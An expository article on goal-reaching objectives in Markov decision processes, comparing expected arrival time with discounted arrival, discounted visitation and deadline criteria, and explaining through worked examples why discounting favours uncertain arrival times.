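# Discounting and expected time to a goal in stochastic Markov decision processes

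## Random arrival times and the ways to score them

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions with random outcomes. At each step, an agent picks an action, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and that action. In many of these problems, the agent should reach a goal state soon. "Soon" needs a precise definition when travel times are random, because the same plan can take three steps on one day and thirty on the next. One option is to minimize the average number of steps. Another, standard in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error), is to maximize the average reward, where the reward for reaching the goal shrinks by a fixed factor with every step of delay. The shortest route is best by both measures when travel times are certain, but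 the best routes can differ when travel times are random.

### A courier with two routes

Suppose a courier has to bring a parcel to a house and has two actions at the start. The safe route follows the main road and gets her to the door in exactly 10 steps. The gamble is to try a lane with a gate across it. Half the time the gate is open and she arrives in 1 step. Otherwise it is shut, and the way round takes another 20 steps, for 21 in all.

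As an MDP, the courier's problem has 31 states: the start, the house, nine places along the road and twenty on the way round. The courier makes a choice only at the start, and the lane is the only random part.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) defines it as a map from states to probabilities over actions, so a policy may choose actions at random. The map can change over time, and a policy whose map stays the same is called stationary. Without randomization, the courier has just two stationary policies, one for each route.

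The arrival time T is the number of steps until the agent first reaches the goal, or infinity if it never does. T is random, and its distribution depends on the policy. On the safe route, T is always 10. On the gamble, T is 1 or 21 with equal probability, so its average is 11, one step more than on the safe route, and it is far more spread out. To compare the two routes, we have to decide how much the average and the spread should each count.

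### Five objectives

Write E for an average over the luck of the journey and P for a probability. Both depend on the policy.

The **expected-time objective** is to minimise E[T]. It can be treated as an undiscounted penalty of one unit for every step the agent spends outside the goal. The problem is old, and people keep rediscovering it. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) lists "pursuit problem", "transient programming", "first passage problem" and "stochastic shortest path problem" among its names.

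The **discounted-arrival objective** is to maximise E[γ^T], where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The agent earns a reward of 1 on first arrival, and each step of delay multiplies that reward by γ. An agent that never arrives earns nothing. In *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026) use T − 1 as the exponent, so that arrival on the first step earns the full reward. This divides every score by γ and does not change the ranking of policies.

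The **discounted-visitation objective** is to maximise the average sum of γ^t over all steps t that the agent spends at the goal, including return visits. Modirshanechi and colleagues call this the "persistent goal" setting, and they multiply each term by 1 − γ to keep the total between 0 and 1. The score depends on T and on whether the agent can stay at the goal after getting there or has to leave and find its way back.

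Speed doesn't matter if the aim is only to maximise the **probability of ever arriving**, P(T < ∞). Chatterjee and colleagues study a version in which the agent must reach the target before it enters a set of bad states. Their examples are an aircraft that must reach its destination without a collision and a portfolio that must reach a target value before it falls below a floor. They prove that, under mild technical conditions, some deterministic stationary policy attains the highest possible probability.

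The last score is the **probability of arriving by a deadline**, P(T ≤ K) for a fixed number of steps K. Modirshanechi and colleagues call this an "opportunity window" and also allow a discount inside the window. The best action can depend on how much time is left before the deadline, so a stationary policy may not be good enough. In Dewanto and Gallagher's basketball example, a shot from beyond half court makes sense only in the final seconds.

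The courier's five scores are below. The visitation row assumes that she stays at the house once she arrives.

| Objective | Safe route | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Expected time, E[T] (lower is better) | 10 | 11 |
| Discounted arrival, E[γ^T] | γ^10 | ½γ + ½γ^21 |
| Discounted visitation | γ^10 / (1 − γ) | (½γ + ½γ^21) / (1 − γ) |
| Probability of ever arriving | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of arriving by step K | 0 up to K = 9, then 1 | ½ from K = 1 to K = 20, then 1 |

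The safe route's expected time is one step shorter, and both routes have the same probability of ever arriving. With a deadline of K steps, the gamble is better when K is at most 9, the safe route is better when K is from 10 to 20, and they tie when K is larger. In the two discounted rows, the better choice depends on γ.

These definitions give the agent zero reward until it arrives, and that choice affects which policy is best. In a control problem that runs for a fixed number of steps, or forever, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that this fails when the process ends on arrival. Suppose the agent earns 1 at the target, loses 1 in the bad set and earns 0 in between. The best policy then maximises the chance of reaching the target before the bad set. If 1 is added to every reward, the agent earns 2 at the target,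 0 in the bad set and 1 for every step in between, so the best policy is to avoid both for as long as possible.

### Discounting as a random deadline

Nobody pays couriers 0.95^T. Yet the discounted-arrival score has an exact meaning as a probability, with no shrinking rewards in it at all.

Suppose that at every step something may stop the process for good. The process survives each step with probability γ and stops with probability 1 − γ, whatever the agent does and wherever it is. Let N be the number of steps the process survives. Surviving at least t steps means surviving t independent trials, so P(N ≥ t) = γ^t. The agent gets to the goal only if T ≤ N. If the journey takes t steps, the chance of that is γ^t, and averaging over the possible journeys gives

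P(T ≤ N) = Σ P(T = t) γ^t = E[γ^T].

Discounted arrival is therefore the probability of reaching the goal before a random deadline. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) gives the average lifetime as γ/(1 − γ) steps, so a discount factor γ of 0.95 corresponds to an average lifetime of 19 steps. At that γ, a courier on the safe route delivers the parcel with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%.

The idea goes back to Shapley (1953), who studied games in which two players with opposed interests move from position to position in *Stochastic Games*. *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games* (Hansen, Koucký and colleagues, 2012) describes the original set-up, in which the payoff was the undiscounted sum of the rewards. At every position, the probabilities of moving on to another position added up to less than one, and the game ended with the remaining probability. Shapley observed that one could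 equally let the probabilities add up to one and multiply the reward at time t by γ^t. The idea carries over easily to MDPs, since an MDP is such a game in which one player has no decisions to make.

Chatterjee and colleagues carry out the derivation for reaching a target. They write the final event as reaching the target strictly before the random clock stops, but their clock can stop at time zero, so the sum gives "no later than", as above.

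The same identity links discounted arrival to the fixed deadlines. The random deadline N equals K with probability (1 − γ)γ^K, so

E[γ^T] = (1 − γ) Σ γ^K P(T ≤ K), summed over K = 0, 1, 2, …

Discounted arrival is a weighted average of the chances of meeting each possible deadline, with weights that shrink geometrically as the deadline gets later. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this kind of averaging to safety constraints, replacing a separate survival requirement for each time horizon with a single requirement at a random time. Expected time is the sum over K of P(T > K), the chance of missing deadline K, with every deadline weighted equally. A missed deadline at step 200 therefore counts as much as one at step 2 under expected time, but much less under discounting.

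The discounted-visitation score, multiplied by 1 − γ, is the probability that the agent is at the goal when the process stops. Arrival requires only that the agent has been at the goal by then. Modirshanechi and colleagues reach the visitation result by starting with an agent that must be at the goal at exactly step K. If the agent doesn't know K and assumes that it follows a geometric distribution, it faces the persistent-goal problem.

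A random deadline of this sort is memoryless. If the process has survived ten steps, its remaining lifetime has the same distribution as it did at the start, so the agent has no reason to change its policy as time passes. With a fixed deadline, the agent may have a reason to change its policy, because each step brings the deadline closer.

All of this assumes that the chance of stopping is the same everywhere. If thieves work the lane and not the main road, a single γ gives the wrong answer for the courier. Dewanto and Gallagher make this point about random termination in general. The fix is to let the stopping probability vary with the state and the action. A remark in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018) credits Shapley with observing that this case works in much the same way.

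### Three readings of the discount factor

The random deadline is a correct reading of the formula even if nothing could actually stop the process, but a problem may include γ for other reasons. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, give three reasons for discounting: it keeps infinite sums finite, it models a preference for earlier reward, and it can represent a probability of termination. People often conflate these reasons, but they should be kept separate because they lead to different conclusions when discounted arrival and expected time disagree.

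On the first reading, γ describes a real, measurable hazard. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers an industrial process with one decision an hour and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. This gives a γ of about 0.999998, and the paper concludes that long-lived engineering systems call for discount factors extremely close to one. If the hazard is real and all that matters is reaching the goal before it strikes, then discounted arrival is the right objective, and a policy with a lower average time but a smaller chance of arriving before the hazard is worse.

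Even a real, constant hazard may not give a constant γ if the agent doesn't know the hazard's size, a case Schultheis and colleagues analyze. If the agent's uncertainty about the hazard follows a gamma distribution with parameters α and β, the expected chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + t/β)^α, a hyperbolic curve that falls more slowly in the long run than any exponential. If the agent survives to time t, it should expect a hazard of α/(β + t), which falls with t because long survival is evidence that the hazard was low all along. Choices can therefore reverse with delay, so that someone who takes a smaller reward today over a larger one tomorrow may prefer to wait the extra day when the options are 365 and 366 days away.

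In the second reading, γ represents a preference or a price. Dewanto and Gallagher note that (1 − γ)/γ acts as an interest rate, so a γ of 0.95 amounts to about 5.3% per step. An employer who would accept 95% of the parcel's value to have it one step sooner has a γ of 0.95 in this sense. But that preference concerns delays of known length, and doesn't by itself settle how the employer feels about an even chance of waiting 1 step or 21. Maximising E[γ^T] uses the curve that describes impatience to rank gambles over time as well. This is a further assumption, and someone could be impatient and still reject it.

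Discounting is also used for convenience. Dewanto and Gallagher call it "artificial" when γ corresponds to nothing in the problem and is part of the solution method. With γ below one, infinite sums of bounded rewards stay finite. Standard planning algorithms repeatedly update their estimates of each state's value, and each update multiplies the largest difference between any two sets of estimates by at most γ, so the estimates converge to the same answer from any starting point. In systems that learn from samples, discounting also makes the estimates less noisy but adds some bias.

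None of this is a reason to want the discounted answer for its own sake. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* calls it unsatisfactory to justify discounting by the finite sums it produces, because this doesn't explain what the discount means. That justification doesn't apply to the courier anyway, since she arrives within 21 steps whatever she does and her expected time is finite without discounting. If her employer wants the lowest average delivery time and a planner discounts only for computational convenience, then choosing a route with a longer average time because of the discount is a mistake by the employer's own standard.

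## Which objectives rank policies alike

Replacing the courier's reward on arrival with a penalty of one unit per step does not fix the planner's mistake if the planner keeps the discount. The penalty then ranks the two routes exactly as the reward did. Without a discount, her total is minus her travel time, so maximizing its average gives the employer the lowest average delivery time.

### A charge for every step

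*First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) describes these two kinds of reward as the typical ways to model a goal, and uses a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal.

Suppose a journey takes T steps. The charges fall at times 0, 1, …, T − 1, so their discounted total is

−(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) = −(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ),

and the average over all possible journeys is

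−(1 − E[γ^T])/(1 − γ).

The policy affects this expression only through E[γ^T], and the total increases with E[γ^T]. A discounted penalty per step therefore ranks all policies in the same order as a discounted reward for reaching the goal. This holds in any environment, for both stationary and nonstationary policies. It also covers runs that never reach the goal, since γ^T is then 0 and the penalties add up to −1/(1 − γ).

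With γ = 0.95, the courier's discounted arrival score is 0.599 on the safe route and 0.645 on the gamble. Her discounted charges are −8.03 and −7.09. The gamble scores higher on both measures, even though it is slower on average. With γ = 1, the charges are −10 and −11, so the safe route scores higher. The employer therefore has to remove the discount to rank the faster route first, because changing the kind of reward alone leaves the ranking the same.

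Under the random deadline, the discounted charge is the average number of steps the courier begins before she arrives or the process stops. At γ = 0.95 this number can't exceed 20, however long the road is. *Hitting time for Markov decision process* (2022) describes a closely related quantity as the expected discounted path length to the first arrival. Other work calls that quantity the "discounted hitting time", a name the paper warns about because the quantity is not the first-hitting time of the underlying process.

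A designer can also combine the two rewards. If the agent earns a on arrival and pays c for each step, its average total is

(a + c/(1 − γ)) E[γ^T] − c/(1 − γ).

The ranking stays the same if the bracket is positive and reverses if it is negative. The bracket can be negative when c is negative, meaning that the agent earns a reward for each step on the way to the goal. In the example from Chatterjee and colleagues, adding 1 to every reward makes a = 2 and c = −1, so the bracket is 2 − 20 = −18 at γ = 0.95.

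*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) includes an experiment that can be used to check the formula numerically. An agent starts at one end of a chain of 60 states, with the goal at the other end and γ = 0.95. The action gap, which is the difference in value between the best action and the next best, was about 0.0024 with a reward of 1 on arrival, 0.0485 with a penalty of 1 per step, and 0.0509 with both. The formula implies that every difference in value between policies should be 1/(1 − γ) = 20 times as large with the penalty as with the arrival reward, and 21 times as large with both. The measured gaps agree with this up to rounding.

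Two rewards can rank policies identically and still differ greatly in how fast a system learns from them. Sowerby and colleagues describe a 1993 analysis of Q-learning by Koenig and Simmons. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. In the analysis, the environment was deterministic and all estimates started at zero. Learning time could grow exponentially with the number of states when the only reward came on arrival, but with a penalty for each step, the number of steps needed grew at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

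The difference comes from what the agent knows before it first reaches the goal. If all its estimates start at zero and every step gives zero reward, it has no reason to prefer any action, so it wanders until it reaches the goal by chance. If each step instead carries a penalty, the actions it has tried look worse than the ones it hasn't, so it keeps trying new ones. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons prove that changing the initial estimates also makes the problem tractable. The penalty is therefore one way to make the agent explore, but with a discount it still doesn't teach the agent to minimise expected time.

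### Counting the visits after arrival

Discounted visitation ranks policies only partly as discounted arrival does, because it also depends on what happens after the agent arrives. With some qualifications, the two objectives have the same best stationary policies, but they can rank two suboptimal policies differently.

Fix a stationary policy and let V(s) be the average discounted number of steps at the goal when the agent starts in state s. Nothing counts before step T. At step T the agent is at the goal, and from then on it behaves just like an agent that started there, because neither the policy nor the environment depends on the past. The only difference is that everything happens T steps later, which multiplies the rest of the score by γ^T. Averaging over T gives

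V(s) = E[γ^T] × V(goal).

Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024) prove this factorisation in *Learning Temporal Distances*. They use it to recover E[γ^T] from visit counts, then turn E[γ^T] into a measure of distance. Modirshanechi and colleagues also prove the factorisation.

The same argument gives the second factor. Let R be the number of steps an agent at the goal takes to be there again. R is 1 if the agent stays put and infinity if it leaves for good. The visit in progress counts as 1, and the visits from the next return onwards are worth E[γ^R] × V(goal), so

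V(goal) = 1/(1 − E[γ^R]).

de Jongh, Boucherie and van Lieshout (2025), in *Controlling the low-temperature Ising model using spatiotemporal Markov decision theory*, derive the result in a very different setting. Their decision maker flips spins on a model of a magnet to drive it into a state where all spins point the same way. Their theorem allows rewards in every state, and it reduces to the formulas above when only one target state pays.

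V(goal) can be as low as 1, if the agent never comes back, and as high as 1/(1 − γ), if it never leaves. With γ = 0.9 that is a tenfold range, easily enough to outweigh a difference in arrival time:

| Policy (γ = 0.9) | E[γ^T] | V(goal) | Discounted visitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives at step 2, leaves for good | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Arrives at step 5, stays | 0.59 | 10 | 5.90 |
| Arrives at step 2, stays | 0.81 | 10 | 8.10 |

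The first policy ranks above the second under discounted arrival but far below it under discounted visitation. Neither is the best available policy under visitation, because if the second agent can stay at the goal, so can the first. The policy in the bottom row takes the fast route to the goal and then stays there.

This is why the two objectives have the same best policies. The first factor depends only on what the agent does away from the goal, while the second depends on its action at the goal and on how fast it returns from wherever that action takes it. Returning to the goal quickly is the same task as reaching it quickly from a different starting state, and by a standard result a single stationary policy can maximise E[γ^T] from every state at once. If that policy also takes the best action at the goal, it maximises both factors. Any policy that falls short on either factor does worse,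 as long as the goal is reachable. Modirshanechi and colleagues state that a stationary policy is optimal for discounted visitation if and only if it is optimal for discounted arrival with no deadline.

The "if and only if" depends on counting arrival time from step 1, as the paper does. For an agent already at the goal, arrival time is then the time to return, so an optimal policy must also act well at the goal. If T is 0 at the goal, as in a plain reading of "steps until the agent first reaches the goal", the action at the goal has no effect on discounted arrival, and a policy could be optimal for arrival yet leave the goal immediately. Every policy that is optimal for visitation is still optimal for arrival, but a policy that is optimal for arrival is optimal for visitation only if it also takes the right action at the goal.

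The argument also assumes that the agent can choose its action in each state independently, which a learning system may not be able to do. If the same parameters determine its behaviour at the goal and on the way there, improving one factor may worsen the other, and the best policy the system can achieve can differ between the two objectives.

Finally, the goal has to be a single state. Suppose the goal is to be anywhere in a park with two gates. The near gate is 2 steps away, but a guard there permanently removes the agent after one step. If the agent uses the far gate, 5 steps away, it can stay. The near gate is better for discounted arrival (0.81 against 0.59), while the far gate is better for discounted visitation (5.90 against 0.81). No policy can achieve both the earlier arrival and the longer stay this time, because how long the agent can stay depends on where it enters.

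*GCHR* (2025), which presents a training method for goal-reaching agents, allows a goal to cover many states and assumes that an agent stays in the goal once it gets there. V is then 1/(1 − γ) at every entrance, so discounted visitation and discounted arrival rank all policies the same way. The courier's two discounted rows agreed because she also stayed at the house.

### Certain travel times

The distinctions mostly disappear when nothing is random. If each action has only one possible result and the policy doesn't randomise, T is a fixed number d and discounted arrival is γ^d. Anyone who knows γ can recover the number of steps from the score:

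d = log(score)/log γ.

With γ = 0.9, a score of 0.59 means 5 steps. For a visitation score, one first has to divide by V(goal).

Since γ^d shrinks as d grows, maximising discounted arrival means taking the shortest path, and so does minimising the sum of the charges, with or without a discount. The shortest path is also optimal for a deadline, because if it misses the deadline, every other path does too. It is optimal for visitation as well, provided that the agent takes the shortest way back after each visit. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that always taking the shortest path is optimal for discounted visitation and for a window of any length, for every γ between 0 and 1.

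The shortest path need not be the only optimal policy. With a deadline of 12 steps and no discount, a path of 10 steps and a path of 12 are equally good. If the objective is instead to be at the goal at one exact step, the shortest path can fail. For example, suppose the agent starts in the state next to the goal and has to alternate between the two. It reaches the goal in 1 step but is there only at odd steps, so it scores nothing if it has to be there at step 2.

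Modirshanechi and colleagues note that some standard benchmarks for goal-reaching agents are deterministic. On those benchmarks, an agent that learns the shortest path is optimal under both the visitation and deadline objectives, so a perfect score is little help in choosing between them when outcomes are random.

*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) assigns a low reward to each of the d steps a policy takes to reach the goal and a high reward to every step after. The discounted total is then an increasing function of γ^d, and the paper concludes that maximising the value is equivalent to minimising the time to the goal. This is correct if d is fixed. If d is random, the average value depends on E[γ^d], and a policy can have both a higher value and a longer average time than another, as the courier's gamble does at γ = 0.95.

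Myers and colleagues also discuss the deterministic case, where their distance is proportional to the number of steps. They say the arrival time is certain in this case because the agent can remain in a state indefinitely, but that ability does not guarantee a certain arrival time. The courier can stay at the house as long as she likes, and her arrival time is still random if she takes the gamble.

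Even in a deterministic environment, the discounted score and the expected time can disagree if the agent randomises. Suppose the goal is one step away and at each step the agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to go or stand still. It takes 2 steps on average. With γ = 0.9, its discounted arrival score is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.818, and taking the logarithm to base γ converts this to 1.90 steps. The gap is small here, and it arises from how discounting treats variation in the arrival time T. It matters for learning systems because many of them randomise deliberately to explore.

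### Crossing a river

When outcomes are random and time is limited, even the best policy can depend on the objective. Modirshanechi and colleagues show this with an agent whose goal is to cross a river. It starts at the first of three spots along the bank. It can walk to the second spot, then the third, and then over a bridge to the far side, which takes three steps and never fails. From the first or second spot, it can jump instead. A successful jump gets it across in one step, and a failed one lands it in the water, where it stays.

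Suppose a jump works 8% of the time from the first spot and 10% of the time from the second. Let γ be 0.5, let K be 2, and suppose that the agent stays on the far side once it gets there. There are three plans worth comparing:

| Objective | Jump at once | Walk one step, then jump | Take the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted visitation | 0.08 | 0.05 | **0.25** |
| At the goal at exactly step 2 | 0.08 | **0.10** | 0 |
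| Discounted arrival, only if by step 2 | **0.04** | 0.025 | 0 |
| Probability of arrival by step 2 | 0.08 | **0.10** | 0 |

The bridge is best under visitation, which has no deadline, because it guarantees a crossing at step 3, while either jump has only a small chance of success. It is also best for expected time, since either jump leaves a large chance of never arriving. Under exact timing, the jump from the second spot is best, because an agent that takes the bridge is still on it at step 2. The discounted window also rules out the bridge, but it halves the value of a crossing for each step of delay. Jumping from the second spot adds only two percentage points to the chance of success, which doesn't make up for the delay, so the agent should jump at once.

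Each of the three plans is best under some objective only when γ is between about 0.283 and 0.8, a fairly steep discount. For visitation, the bridge beats an immediate jump when γ² is greater than 0.08, which gives the lower bound. In the discounted window, jumping at once beats walking first when γ is below 0.08/0.10 = 0.8. At γ = 0.95, the best plan in the window is to walk and then jump, as with exact timing, and the bridge remains best for visitation. Visitation and the deadline can therefore still favor different plans under a mild discount, but this depends on the deadline. With K = 3 and γ = 0.5, the bridge is best in every row of the table.

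With a deadline, the best action at the second spot depends on how many steps are left, so no stationary policy is right there in every case. An agent with one step left should jump, but with two steps left it should walk, because two steps are enough for the bridge.

### The option to wait

In the table, the rows for exact timing and for the probability of arrival by step 2 are identical because an agent that jumps across at step 1 is still on the far side at step 2.

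Modirshanechi and colleagues prove a general version, in which every state has a waiting action that keeps the agent where it is. The highest achievable probability of being at the goal at exactly step K then equals the highest achievable probability of arriving by step K, and some policy attains both. The first probability can't exceed the second, because an agent that is at the goal at step K must have arrived by then. Conversely, any policy for the deadline can be changed so that the agent waits as soon as it reaches the goal, which means it is at the goal at step K whenever it arrived in time. The proof uses the waiting action only at the goal, so the agent doesn't need one in other states.

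If the agent that alternates between the goal and the neighboring state can wait, it reaches the goal at step 1, stays, and is certain to be there at step 2. If it can't wait, it still reaches the goal by step 2, but it isn't there at exactly step 2. Even when waiting is possible, an agent trained only to arrive by step K may leave afterwards, because its objective doesn't reward staying.

Waiting does not remove the effect of a discount. The theorem applies to a window with γ = 1. In the river example, the agent can stay on the far side, but the best plan in the discounted window is still to jump at once.

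These differences matter in practice because many training methods fit only one of the objectives. Modirshanechi and colleagues sort several methods for training goal-reaching agents by the objective they fit. C-Learning and contrastive RL rely on the structure of the visitation objective. Hindsight Experience Replay, in its simplest form, treats the state where an attempt ended as the goal the agent had been aiming for, which is close to exact timing. Goal GAN uses the probability of reaching a goal within K steps, so it fits a deadline. Modirshanechi and colleagues warn that training on one objective and testing on another may greatly reduce performance. Their river environment shows that such a loss is possible, but one constructed environment isn't enough to establish how common or how large the loss is elsewhere. In the example above, an agent with the best policy for visitation takes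 the bridge and scores 0 on exact timing, where the best possible score is 0.10.

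## Why discounting favours uncertain arrival times

The agent that tossed a coin before each step needed 2 steps on average, but its discounted score equalled that of a certain arrival after 1.90 steps. In any environment and under any policy, a random arrival time gets the same score under discounted arrival as a certain arrival earlier than its average.

### A curve that flattens

Arriving at step t is worth γ^t. As t grows, this value falls steeply at first and then more slowly, because each step of delay removes the same fraction of the remaining value. For the courier at γ = 0.9, a certain arrival at step 11 would be worth 0.314. Arriving ten steps sooner would raise that by 0.586, to 0.900, while arriving ten steps later would lower it by only 0.204, to 0.109. The lane with the gate offers an even chance of these two arrival times, so it is worth more than a certain arrival at step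 11.

The general result is a case of Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function (one that curves upwards) is at least as large as the function of the average. Write m for E[T] and suppose that it is finite. The second derivative of γ^t is (ln γ)²γ^t, which is positive everywhere, so the curve lies above its tangent at m except where the two touch:

γ^t ≥ γ^m + (t − m) γ^m ln γ.

Now put the random time T in place of t and average both sides. T − m averages to zero, so the last term drops out, leaving

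E[γ^T] ≥ γ^(E[T]).

The two sides are equal only if T is certain. If the average time is infinite, the right-hand side is 0 and the inequality still holds.

The proof requires only that the discount function be convex, so it also covers discounting that isn't exponential. In *Optimal Investment to Reach a Financial Goal*, Liang, Strub and colleagues (2026) study an investor who trades until she can afford something like a house, and who maximises the average of a discount function evaluated at the time she reaches that goal. She likes variation in the arrival time where the function is convex and dislikes it where the function is concave. This account comes from Ebert (2020), who in *Decision making when things are only a matter of time* calls such variation "time risk", the risk of something happening sooner or later. The hyperbolic discount function that comes from not knowing the size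 of a hazard is also convex, so an agent that switches from exponential to hyperbolic discounting still prefers variable arrival times.

Jensen's inequality compares a random time with a fixed time that has the same average. The courier's routes have different averages, 10 steps and 11, so she also needs to know how large the effect is.

### The equivalent certain time

The equivalent certain time of a random arrival is the fixed delay c that has the same score, so γ^c = E[γ^T]. With λ = −ln γ, taking logarithms gives

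c = −ln E[γ^T] / λ.

λ is the discount rate per step. It is close to 1 − γ when γ is near one: about 0.105 at γ = 0.9, and 0.01005 at γ = 0.99. The policy with the highest discounted score also has the smallest c. Since c comes in steps, we can hold it directly against the average arrival time, and by Jensen's inequality it is never the larger of the two.

An expansion for small λ shows where the difference comes from. Since γ^T = e^(−λT), the exponential series gives

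E[γ^T] = 1 − λE[T] + λ²E[T²]/2 − …

and because ln(1 + x) = x − x²/2 + …,

ln E[γ^T] = −λE[T] + λ²(E[T²] − E[T]²)/2 − …

The bracket is the variance of T. Dividing by −λ gives

c = E[T] − λVar(T)/2 + λ²κ₃/6 − …,

where κ₃ is the average of (T − E[T])³. To a first approximation, then, each unit of variance takes λ/2 steps off the equivalent certain time.

The κ₃ term measures the skew of the arrival time. When the distribution has a long tail of late outcomes, κ₃ is positive and lengthens the equivalent certain time. Suppose one route takes 10 steps with probability 0.9 and 20 otherwise, while another takes 12 steps with probability 0.9 and 2 otherwise. Both have a mean of 11 and a variance of 9. At γ = 0.9 their equivalent certain times are 10.6 and 10.4, so the agent picks the second route, which has a small chance of a very early arrival. Ebert calls this preference prudent discounting.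 It depends on the third derivative of the discount curve, just as the preference for variance depends on the second.

Economists call c a certainty equivalent. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) study a family of such summaries in *Monotone Additive Statistics*. They observe that when independent delays follow one another, their certainty equivalents add up, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. They also observe that c lies between the average arrival time, which it approaches as γ goes to 1, and the earliest possible arrival time, which it approaches as γ goes to 0.

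### The courier's choice

The safe route has an equivalent certain time of 10 steps at every γ. The gamble's arrival time has an average of 11 steps and a variance of 100, since both outcomes lie 10 steps from the average. The last column below estimates the gamble's equivalent certain time as 11 − 50λ, using only the average and the variance.

| γ | Safe route's score | Gamble's score | Gamble's equivalent certain time | Variance estimate |
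|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.250 | 2.0 | −23.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.505 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.599 | 0.645 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| 0.98 | 0.817 | 0.817 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.900 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

At γ = 0.9 the courier should take the gamble. She should prefer it even to a route that always takes 7 steps, although the gamble averages 11. At γ = 0.99 she should take the main road. Under the variance estimate, the two options are equally good when 50λ equals the one step by which the gamble is slower on average. That gives λ = 0.02, or γ = 0.9802, and solving ½γ + ½γ^21 = γ^10 exactly gives 0.9801.

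The random deadline helps explain the switch. At γ = 0.9 the process lasts only 9 steps on average, so the deadline usually comes before she arrives by the main road. The lane gets her there at once half the time, which makes it the better choice even if the way round were far longer than 20 steps. At γ = 0.99 the process lasts 99 steps on average, so she usually arrives before the deadline even if she has to take the way round. The main road is then better because the lane takes one step longer on average.

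More generally, if one plan is slower than another by Δ steps on average but has V more variance, discounting favours the slower plan once λ exceeds roughly 2Δ/V. This rule is reliable only while the spread of arrival times is small compared with 1/λ. The gamble's standard deviation is 10 steps. At γ = 0.99, 1/λ is about 99 steps and the estimate is almost exact. At γ = 0.9, 1/λ is 9.5 steps and the estimate is off by three-quarters of a step. At γ = 0.5, 1/λ is 1.4 steps and the estimate is a nonsensical negative number.

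Liang and colleagues' investor faces a much richer version of this choice, since she can adjust her holdings continuously. They find that greater impatience makes her take more risk, and makes her more likely both to reach the goal early and to end up with only a small part of it funded. Not all her risk-taking comes from the curvature of the discount function. She may never reach the goal if she keeps everything in the risk-free asset, so she has a reason to hold risky assets even apart from timing risk. In some of their cases she holds more risky assets as their expected return falls.

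### Trying until it works

The courier's gamble has two outcomes, which makes it easy to calculate but a little artificial. Random delay more often comes from an action that sometimes fails and that the agent must then repeat.

Suppose an agent faces a stuck door with the goal on the other side. Each push takes one step and opens the door with probability 0.1, independently of earlier pushes, so opening it takes 10 steps on average. Another route to the goal takes exactly 8 steps.

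Let x be the discounted score of pushing until the door opens. A push takes one step, which costs a factor of γ, and after a failure the agent is back where it started. Hence

x = γ(0.1 + 0.9x), so x = 0.1γ/(1 − 0.9γ).

At γ = 0.9, the value of pushing is 0.09/0.19, or 0.474, the same as reaching the goal in exactly 7.1 steps. The way round scores 0.430, so the agent pushes, even though pushing takes two steps longer on average, with a 43% chance of needing more than 8 pushes and a 12% chance of needing more than 20. The agent takes the way round only when γ is above about 0.94.

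The discounting agent also never switches to the way round, even if it is still available. The chance that the next push opens the door stays the same, as does the chance that the random deadline arrives at the next step, so after thirty failed pushes the agent faces the same problem as at the start. Past failures don't change the choice of an agent that minimises expected time either, but that agent would have taken the way round at the start.

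If the courier had to get through such a door after her gamble with the gate, the equivalent certain times for the gate and the door at γ = 0.9 would add up to about 13.6 steps, while the average total time would be 21 steps.

The variance estimate is much too low here. The number of pushes has a variance of 90, so the estimate is 10 − 45λ, or 5.3 steps at γ = 0.9, while the true value is 7.1. Waiting times of this kind have a long late tail, and including the κ₃ term raises the estimate to 8.4, which is too high. Adding further terms improves the estimate only slowly, and the series does not converge when γ is below 0.9, the chance that a single push fails. The equivalent certain time still exists for these values of γ, but it must be computed from the full formula.

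### Exponential utility over time

Decision theory describes attitudes to risk by assigning a utility to each outcome and ranking gambles by their average utility. When the outcome is a total reward, an agent with a linear utility is risk-neutral, one with a convex utility is risk-seeking, and one with a concave utility is risk-averse. Suppose the agent receives an undiscounted reward of −1 per step, for a total of W = −T. Then γ^T = e^(λW), where λ = −ln γ, so maximising the average of γ^T means maximising the average of an exponential utility of W. This utility is convex, so the agent is risk-seeking, and more strongly so when λ is larger.

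Howard and Matheson introduced exponential utility into the theory of MDPs in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972). They assumed a constant sensitivity to risk, ranked policies by the certain reward that the decision maker would accept in place of the uncertain one, and gave algorithms for processes of finite and infinite duration. They allowed the sensitivity to have either sign, and the sign opposite to the one that corresponds to discounting describes an agent that dislikes timing risk.

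Exponential utility is useful here because it has what Howard and Matheson called the delta property: if every outcome of a gamble improves by the same amount, the certainty equivalent improves by that amount too. Ten steps already spent therefore add ten to the equivalent certain time of every option and don't change the ranking. Only linear and exponential utilities have this property.

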